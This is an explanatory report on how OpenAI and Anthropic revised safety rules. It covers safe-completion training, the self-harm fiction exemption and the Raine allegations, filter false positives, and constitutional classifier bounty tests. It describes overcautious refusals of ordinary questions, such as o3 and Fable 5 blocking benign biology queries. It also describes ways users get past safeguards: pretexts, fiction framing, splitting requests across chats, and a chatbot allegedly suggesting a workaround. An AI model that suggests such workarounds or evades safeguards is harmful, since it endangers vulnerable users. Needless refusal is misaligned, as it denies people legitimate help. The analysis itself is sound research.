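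OpenAI also rewrote the policy it enforces with the safety score. The new test for illicit behaviour is "meaningful facilitation", or whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves operate is now acceptable, while step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting a theft is not. As under the older approach, if the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

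### Getting back into an email account

Yuan and colleagues give account recovery as an example of a dual-use request. Suppose someone asks, "How do I get into an email account if I've lost the phone it sends codes to?" The account may not be theirs. The table compares three responses, with invented scores. It simplifies the older scheme to a rule that rewards answering a prompt labelled harmless and refusing one labelled harmful.

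| Response | Older reward, prompt labelled harmless | Older reward, prompt labelled harmful | *h* | *s* | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, including ways round the identity check | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The provider's official recovery steps | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Under the older rule, the response depends on how the request is labelled. Adding "it's my own account" might be enough to change the label, and the rule then allows an answer that gives ways around the identity check. Under the new rule, an answer that gives the official steps scores best whoever is asking. Those steps give the owner what she needs but don't help an intruder, because the form requires proof of ownership that he doesn't have.

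If the user adds that he wants to read his ex-girlfriend's messages, the model should refuse to give even the official steps. If he leaves that out and asks again in a new chat, the model will probably give him the steps. Hiding his purpose gets him only information that OpenAI was willing to give anyone.

### What changed in the tests

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, roughly two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. An AI grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone. Responses were graded as safe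 or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and safe responses were also graded for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with a good alternative can score 3. Within the malicious group, safety fell slightly on prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor, which would fit a reward that allows slight violations in exchange for helpfulness, though the experiment does not isolate that cause. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious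 ones.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader that had not seen the policy rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful.

An AI grader applying the same policy that the training rewarded tends to favour the trained model. Yuan and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison.

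| Models compared | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair gives the cleaner comparison, and its gain in helpfulness is much larger than its gain in safety. The average safety gain is modest, but reviewers rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe after the new training, so the change was bigger among the worst answers.

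All these prompts were fixed in advance. ChatGPT users had written them to earlier models, and nobody in the experiments could follow up on a partial answer by asking for the missing part. The results are good evidence that the new criterion works better than the old one on existing requests, but they don't show how well it will work once people are used to it.

### Refusing with an alternative

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of refusals based on research into how people politely say no. It gives an outside view of what models now do besides refusing outright. The taxonomy records whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it did not, and how it phrased the refusal. Li and colleagues applied it to 16 model configurations, each responding to the same 200 harmful prompts. In 77% of cases, the model replied without complying.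 Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the act would cause, and 23% gave no reason.

The taxonomy distinguishes offering to help with something else from providing that help. Li and colleagues identify providing the help with safe completion. The percentages below are shares of each model's refusals, and one refusal can appear in several columns.

| Model | No reason given | Apologises | Offers an alternative | Provides an alternative |
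|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 13% | 67% |

The jump in how often GPT-5 provided alternatives, compared with GPT-4o, is what one would expect from the new training. GPT-5 was not more permissive on these prompts. It declined 88% of them, while GPT-4o declined 78.5%. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro provided alternatives as often as GPT-5, so a developer evidently doesn't need OpenAI's published method to get this behaviour. GPT-5.3, a later OpenAI model, provided them 39% of the time, down from 66% for GPT-5, and usually just offered to. The AI judge that labelled the responses agreed with human coders on this feature 83% of the time, which makes small differences unreliable, but the drop between these two models is not small.

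Because the prompts were chosen to be harmful, they mostly test how a model declines and reveal little about partial answers to dual-use questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may influence whether a user rephrases the request, but they studied only the models and did not test this. An explanation could plausibly help an honest user find something useful to do next, or show a dishonest user which part of the request to disguise.

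### Was disguise the reason?

As one reason for OpenAI's change, Yuan and colleagues write that refusal training can fail when users hide a harmful purpose in an innocent-looking query. They describe jailbreaks that start with a pretext, such as coursework or security research, and then push the model from general discussion towards working details. They also give two reasons that do not depend on how anyone reacts. A choice between full compliance and refusal is too crude for dual-use questions even if every user is honest, and newer models can make finer distinctions.

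OpenAI's other explanations emphasize disguise less. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's summary for general readers, describes the problem as unclear intent. In September 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, to match the new training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give only one reason for that change, which is that it should lead to "more helpful and transparent" responses.

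OpenAI's evidence for the first link is thin. In the jailbreak studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, researchers devised the attacks themselves. These studies show that disguising a request can work, but they don't measure how many users try it. The chat logs are better evidence that people retry after refusals. OpenAI offers no evidence for the second link, because Yuan and colleagues used a single sample of prompts to compare models and did not compare periods.

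The third link is partly satisfied. The revision is public and dated, and OpenAI changed the written definition of the illicit category as well as the reward. Disguised requests strengthened the case for the change, but there were two other reasons for it. Even without disguised requests, o3 would still have refused honest customers with fireworks questions, and OpenAI would still have had more capable models to take advantage of. Those two reasons could probably have justified the change on their own, so this case does not demonstrate a loop.

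OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback, problems found internally, changes in policy, and new capabilities or products as the usual causes of revisions. OpenAI could learn that users are adapting to a rule through public feedback or internal findings, but the document doesn't list such adaptation as a separate cause. It therefore doesn't settle whether users' adaptation led to the change from judging intent to judging output.

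OpenAI seems to have kept this approach. The October 2025 Model Spec refers to categories that require "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's summaries of the next two revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, cover topics such as rules for teenagers and the handling of false premises, and don't mention a return to the older scheme. The August revision also removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering.

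### Where rewording still pays

The reward models read the prompt as well as the response, so a plausible pretext could still make the same content look safer. If the safety score depended only on the content of the answer, a pretext wouldn't help the user. The fireworks example isn't enough to tell how much this happens, because Yuan and colleagues show GPT-5's answer only to the innocent-looking version of the prompt. A better test would use many pairs of prompts that request the same information in different words, and measure how often the answers differ under each kind of training.

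Some effects of wording are also intentional. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes two requests for the volume of a sphere with a radius of one metre. The model should refuse when the user asks for help building a bomb and says they need to know how much explosive to buy, but it should calculate the volume when the user only asks for the volume of "a spherical bomb". OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse it. A user can avoid the refusal by not stating their purpose, but the formula is in school textbooks, so they gain no dangerous information by doing so. When the purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume good intentions, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It could not check the answer, and the question would mainly help people willing to lie.

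Judging output instead of intent gives users who want restricted details a reason to split up their requests rather than explain who they are. A user can ask for a general overview and then a series of small clarifications, each too minor to count as meaningful facilitation. A grader that reads the whole conversation may detect that the answers add up, but not if the user spreads the questions over several chats. OpenAI also lets its models translate or summarise restricted text that a user pastes in, reasoning that the user already has it, but the models should not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions. This gives users who have part of a restricted document a reason to paste it in.

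People who legitimately need the details also lose a way to get them. Under the old scheme, a professional could sometimes get a full answer by explaining why she was asking, but so could anyone who gave the same explanation. Under the new one, the model should refer a licensed fireworks technician to the manufacturer's data sheet however she phrases the question. A developer that wants to give her more has to find out who she is. OpenAI does this in computer security, where its *Changelog* lists special access for approved defenders from August 2026.

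## Self-harm rules and requests framed as fiction

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT should not, by default, explain how to take one's own life, but should help an adult who is writing a story that depicts a suicide. His reason was that OpenAI wants to "treat our adult users like adults". Many novels and plays include a suicide, and a model that refused to discuss the subject could not help writers with those scenes.

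The exemption has the same weakness as the locksmith's pretext. Anyone can claim to be writing a story, and the system can't check. With self-harm, though, the person who gets past the rule is usually the person it is meant to protect.

Altman's wording does not specify how much detail the story may contain. A scene can depict a death without working as instructions, and safe-completion training, which OpenAI had introduced a month earlier, rewards the model for writing such scenes. The exemption and the ban on instructions are therefore compatible, provided the model still withholds instructions when a user asks for more realism.

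### The Raine allegations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, lists claims of wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports as fact that Raine got past the safeguards by presenting his requests as material for writing or world-building, a workaround the chatbot itself had suggested. Creative Collaboration's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) attributes the claim about the chatbot's suggestion to the lawsuit, which is safer because a complaint contains allegations, not court findings. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety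 first on ChatGPT*, a news report from December 2025.

If the allegation is true, this is an unusual case of the first link. Users normally learn a category's boundary by trial and error or from other users. Here a user would have learned from the system's own reply which description moved his request across the boundary. When a model's refusal includes an explanation of the exceptions, people learn how to qualify for an exception, even if they had no plan to deceive the model.

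Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had also flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. A user can't react to a flag he never hears about, as he could to a refusal. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources in these conversations but often did not, so much of the flagging may have had no effect that he could notice.

### What the written rule allowed

In October 2025 the family's lawyers added a claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules before the death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported the same day. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The lawyers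 also say that Raine's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

OpenAI dates the first change differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the parents sued, the company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Both accounts could be partly right, because OpenAI may have changed its training and its written policy at different times.

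The February 2025 Model Spec supports only part of the lawyers' description. OpenAI put self-harm under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. But it still wrote that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and it gave this rule the highest level of authority, which neither users nor outside developers can override. In the example that follows the rule, the model declines a request for methods and refers the user to a crisis line.

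The self-harm rule also had no exception for fiction. The Model Spec's exception for creative contexts was in its rule on erotica and gore. Creative Collaboration links the alleged workaround to looser safeguards on role-play and fictional scenarios that OpenAI introduced that February. This is possible, because a model trained to apply looser safeguards to fiction in general may also apply them to a subject where the written rule hasn't changed. Neither the press reports nor the Model Spec provides the evidence about training needed to show that this happened.

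The lawyers also call OpenAI's instructions contradictory, since the model had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. The instructions don't strictly contradict each other, because a counsellor can stay with someone and still refuse to discuss methods. But the objection is stronger given that OpenAI admitted in August that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. An instruction never to end the conversation makes long exchanges more likely. OpenAI still kept the wording about never changing or quitting the conversation in the Model Spec it published on 27 October, five days after the amended complaint.

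### No exception for teenagers

In his September post, Altman withdrew the fiction exemption for users under 18. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them "even in a creative writing setting". If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents or, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Three weeks earlier, it had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

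Because the rule makes no exception for fiction when the user is a teenager, teenagers gain nothing by falsely presenting a request as fiction. But the rule also restricts teenagers who really are writing fiction. A 17-year-old working on a story about a friend's death should get less help under it than an 18-year-old who types the same words.

The new rule also gives teenagers a reason to pass as adults. OpenAI already had protections for people who said at sign-up that they were under 18, but teenagers could avoid them by giving a false date of birth. The company therefore began to build a system that estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage rules. An adult novelist treated as a teenager loses the exemption until she proves her age.

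OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The announcement is less categorical than Altman's post. Under the principles, the model should take extra care with self-harm, among other subjects, but the announcement doesn't repeat the post's ban on discussing self-harm in creative writing. OpenAI later offered its teen safety policies to outside developers, who can now apply the same categories to their own users.

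Adults kept the exemption. The commentary *A Bad Reason for ChatGPT to Talk About Suicide* criticises Altman for justifying it on the grounds of user freedom.

### Emotional reliance and other new categories

The October 2025 Model Spec widened the self-harm rule to cover delusions and mania. It also requires the model to respond with the same care when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't mentioned suicide. In one example, a user who has just lost a job asks an ambiguous shopping question. The model should respond to the possible danger without answering the question. OpenAI counts a reply that offers sympathy and then answers it as a violation.

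On the same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added two categories to the standard tests for new models. One covers mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis. The other is emotional reliance, for which a typical sign is an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated how common each problem was and how far an update to GPT-5 had improved the responses:

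| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after the update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

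The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

The automated scores rose most in the two new categories. OpenAI wrote the definitions, trained the updated model to meet them and graded it against them, so the earlier model scored low partly because it had never been trained to meet them. The clinicians' ratings are a better guide, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When experts differ that often, a score of 97% mainly measures how well the model follows OpenAI's definition. OpenAI reported a smaller rise, from 0.874 to 0.933, on another of its benchmarks, which tests responses to users who express an intent to harm themselves.

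Emotional reliance is closer to Hacking's kinds of people than the lock or fireworks examples are. It describes how a person lives with a machine, and nobody could have been emotionally reliant on ChatGPT in 2015. The user may also learn of the classification, at least indirectly, from the model's reply. In OpenAI's example, someone says they prefer talking to AI, and the model replies that it is there to add to what other people give them, not to replace those people. A user who hears this might turn to friends, or might stop mentioning the preference. Only the first would be an improvement, but a classifier that reads the messages would record the same decline in emotional reliance in both cases.

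### Users who felt misjudged

Interviews give some evidence of how people react when a model misjudges them. Tang surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 worked in mental health. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while looking for support. Tang then interviewed six users and ten professionals, including therapists, psychologists and peer support specialists.

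Many of the users felt the model had wrongly treated them as risky. One was chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he aged, and the model told him it could not give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side, and began to wonder what the company might do with what he had said. A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance mentioned a prayer ritual, and it replied that it could not break curses for her. She found such responses insulting. Neither example concerns self-harm, but both show a model reacting to a surface resemblance to risky requests.

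The professionals compared this with how they assess danger. One described asking a client whether he has a plan, then whether he intends to act on it, then whether he has the means, with each yes raising the level of concern and response. Several users similarly wanted a chance to explain themselves before the model refused.

They were divided on refusals. One warned that a person who already feels hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another thought that handing the user over to a human was still safest, because nobody can predict how a user will take what the model says. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals in the survey gave refusals an average rating of 4.07, and users gave them 3.64.

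Two remarks are directly relevant to feedback. The woman with the prayer ritual switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused her requests. One professional said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, clients often get upset and vow to tell her nothing more. This resembles Laimann's account of patients who stopped reporting voices to avoid a schizophrenia diagnosis. When clients withdraw, a therapist can try to repair the relationship, but a chatbot may only receive fewer messages that contain warning signs.

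Tang doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. The participants volunteered, and the refusal scenarios in the survey came mostly from online complaints, which tend to describe bad experiences.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate filter for something rare can be wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. For illustration, suppose that 0.15% of a million users are at risk, borrowing OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a filter flags 95% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These two accuracy figures are invented.

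| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 0.125,

or one in eight. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of the users who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that they greatly outnumber the others. For single messages the result is worse. If 0.05% of messages contain a real sign of risk, the same filter is right about one flagged message in 22.

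A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more at-risk users. Suppose the developer raises specificity to 99.9% and sensitivity drops to 70%. About half of the flagged users would then be true positives, but the filter would miss 450 at-risk users, up from 75.

The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. It may be acceptable for a model to ask seven unnecessary gentle questions for each useful one, but seven unnecessary calls to parents or the police would be much harder to justify. The professionals grade their responses for this reason, and it is also a reason to worry about any system that attaches one strong response to a single score.

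False alarms also affect who reacts to the category. In this example, seven of every eight people with a reason to change their wording were never at risk. If they learn to avoid triggering the filter, the people who still trigger it are more likely to need help, and the filter becomes more accurate. This would be the kind of stabilising feedback Laimann describes. If people at risk also learn to avoid triggering the filter, it misses more of them. Nobody seems to have measured which group adapts faster.

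### Reading one chat in the light of another

OpenAI's main change in 2026 was to let ChatGPT use more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes in which a separate model records earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to consult in later chats. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and intends them only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

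Although the company doesn't mention fiction, safety summaries should narrow the exemption for adults without changing its wording. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday opens a new chat and asks for help with a story about a suicide. Without a safety summary, the model can't distinguish him from any other writer. With one, it has a reason to address his suicidal thoughts as well as the story, while a novelist with no such history still gets the help she asked for. People in the WildChat logs who sent a refused prompt again also had the most success when they did so in a new chat.

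In OpenAI's tests, the rate of safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. In tests that spanned several conversations, it rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remained. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the summaries.

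Context can correct a mistaken flag or preserve one. In evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which leaves some room for error. If a summary treats a line from someone's short story as a confession, the error can affect the writer's other chats until the summary expires. Because the summary is a record about a person, its errors can last longer than the effect of a wrongly refused request, which usually ends with the conversation.

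### What prompted the revisions

OpenAI revised its self-harm rules several times in under a year, and some of the revisions changed the written definitions. This would be a looping effect only if the revisions were caused by changes in what users asked for.

The August 2025 announcement points to other causes. OpenAI wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had led it to publish sooner than planned. It promised to strengthen safeguards in long conversations and adjust the thresholds of classifiers that had underestimated how serious some content was. These faults in the system would have needed fixing even if no user had tried to evade the safeguards.

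The September ban on discussing suicide with teenagers, even in fiction, is the best candidate for a loop, because it blocks the method Raine had allegedly used. It came three weeks after the lawsuit and, as PC Gamer reported, while the US Senate was holding hearings on the harms of chatbots. Altman attributed the ban to conversations with experts and a judgement that safety should outweigh privacy and freedom for minors. He didn't mention teenagers presenting their requests as fiction. OpenAI may well have had the allegation in mind, but the ban would then be a response to one publicised case, not to the widespread change that Tsou requires.

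Clinical advice seems to have mattered more in October. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing or rating model responses or advising on the approach, and outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions. The company also studied real conversations to find where risks arose, so users' behaviour informed the new categories too. But finding that some people depend heavily on a chatbot doesn't show that they have changed in response to a rule.

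Complaints created pressure to loosen the rules. On 14 October, in a post quoted by HODL FM, Altman conceded that the mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental-health problems. He promised adults more freedom but, according to Fortune (2025), said this was not a retreat from the mental-health guardrails. As with votes against refusals, users influenced the rules through their opinions, without changing their requests.

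Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits in November, and *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) presented the December principles as a response to growing pressure over safety. But such pressure has limits, since OpenAI kept the instruction never to quit a conversation even after the family's lawyers had singled it out.

The first link has some support if the Raine allegation is true. The chat logs also show that people often retry refused requests on subjects other than self-harm. The second link has almost no support. Testing it would require counting how many self-harm requests were framed as fiction before and after each revision, using the same measure throughout, and OpenAI has published no such count. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change, so a rise in the 0.15% figure would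 not show which of the three had changed.

Legislation may also make parts of the category harder to revise. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. ChatGPT already directed people to the 988 line in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. One of Tang's interviewees avoids 988 because she worries about her privacy and about police coming to her door. If many users began hiding suicidal thoughts for that reason, an operator covered by the law could reword the referral but not drop it.

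## Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons

Unlike self-harm rules, which mostly protect the user, rules about chemical and biological weapons protect everyone else, and a developer has to assume that a few people will work hard to get past them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays people to attack its filters for these weapons and publishes the changes it makes afterwards. This makes the third link of the test, from a reaction to a revision, much easier to check than it was at OpenAI.

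### From a written list to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden content. Their list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, making, formulating or delivering any substance on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. It also forbids help with evading the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The list of permitted content is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, cleaning products and even very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes that involve no chemistry, such as phishing, because this filter is meant to block only content about chemical weapons.

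A version of Claude without safety training then writes questions for every entry on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known styles of attack. Sharma and colleagues mix in harmless text from contractors and train two filters on the result, one for the user's messages and one for Claude's answers.

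The output filter gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. During training, the engineers gradually change which score counts:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the score at token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the filter is used, since a single high score ends the answer. But training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because the filter learns from only one token at a time.

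To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of values and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the filters to raise the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. Anthropic therefore first decides how many harmless questions it is willing to block, and the share of attacks caught depends on that limit.

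When the list changes, engineers generate new examples and retrain the filter, without having to collect anything from users. They also revise the list in response to the filter's mistakes, which doesn't require any reaction from users. For example, if the filter blocks too many questions on a harmless subject, they can add that subject to the permitted side and retrain.

### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, they invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none with a jailbreak that drew answers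 to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. Many of the highest-scoring reports did well by exploiting the automatic grading, not by getting past the filters. The testers had adapted to the grading, which decided their pay and was easier to beat than the filters.

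Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reason is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice has to get all of them right. They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps. With an unguarded model, the novice succeeds at each step 95% of the time, so the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13. Against the prototype, they assume full answers to 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers, which work half the time, to the rest. The chance per step is then

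0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the chance of finishing is 0.77⁵⁰, about 2 in a million. This depends heavily on the steps being independent. As Sharma and colleagues concede, real people can recover from a mistake by asking again. Someone with training who is stuck at a single step might also need only one answer, and for that person Willison's partial jailbreak would be enough.

The second version of the filters covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against Claude alone, compared with 4.4% when the filters were added. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the filters made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

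The filters affected people who ask about chemistry more than that average suggests. On chemistry questions from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and Sharma and colleagues found that the filters blocked another 3.4%. In two standard knowledge tests, the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions and 26% of the very difficult ones, so a filter like this most hinders people who know the subject well.

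In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them (a two-person team) with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who had passed at least one question and estimated that they had spent 3,700 hours in total. It paid the winners $55,000. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to each discovery.

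### What the testers changed

Anthropic redesigned the filters in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing had exposed two classes of weakness in the original filters. Part of the problem was that the system judged questions and answers separately, and an answer can look harmless when read without its question. The new filter reads both together while Claude is writing.

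This increased the compute needed for filtering by 50%, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses little compute. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude has already computed while producing its answer. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second filter 0.45.

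The table compares the four designs. A serious gap is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Running cost (original = 100) | Serious gaps | Attempts | Gaps per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters (original) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
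| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly requires less computation than the original, but whether it is more robust is less certain because testers found so few gaps. If it were no better than the original, testers would find between three and four gaps on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty terms along the way, and the designs guarded different versions of Claude.

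Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the third design that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme broke that design with much effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a design only against the people who take part, and the most capable attackers may not be among them.

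Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the summary for general readers, reports an 87% reduction in refusals of harmless queries. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. The final design's main advantage for harmless users is probably that Anthropic can afford to run it without weakening it.

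### What ordinary users changed

A low average rate didn't prevent a public row in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), says the model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When a filter fires, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

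Some ordinary questions triggered the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" and getting a fallback. Within days, the same question got a normal answer. In early July, users posted screenshots of blocked questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, as NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported. The notice to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". The screenshots are weak evidence of how often this happened, because people share the silliest examples.

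Anthropic changed the biology filter on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the filter with expert advice before retraining it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. If the new filter misses nothing important, most of the earlier fallbacks must have been on questions that Anthropic considers safe to answer.

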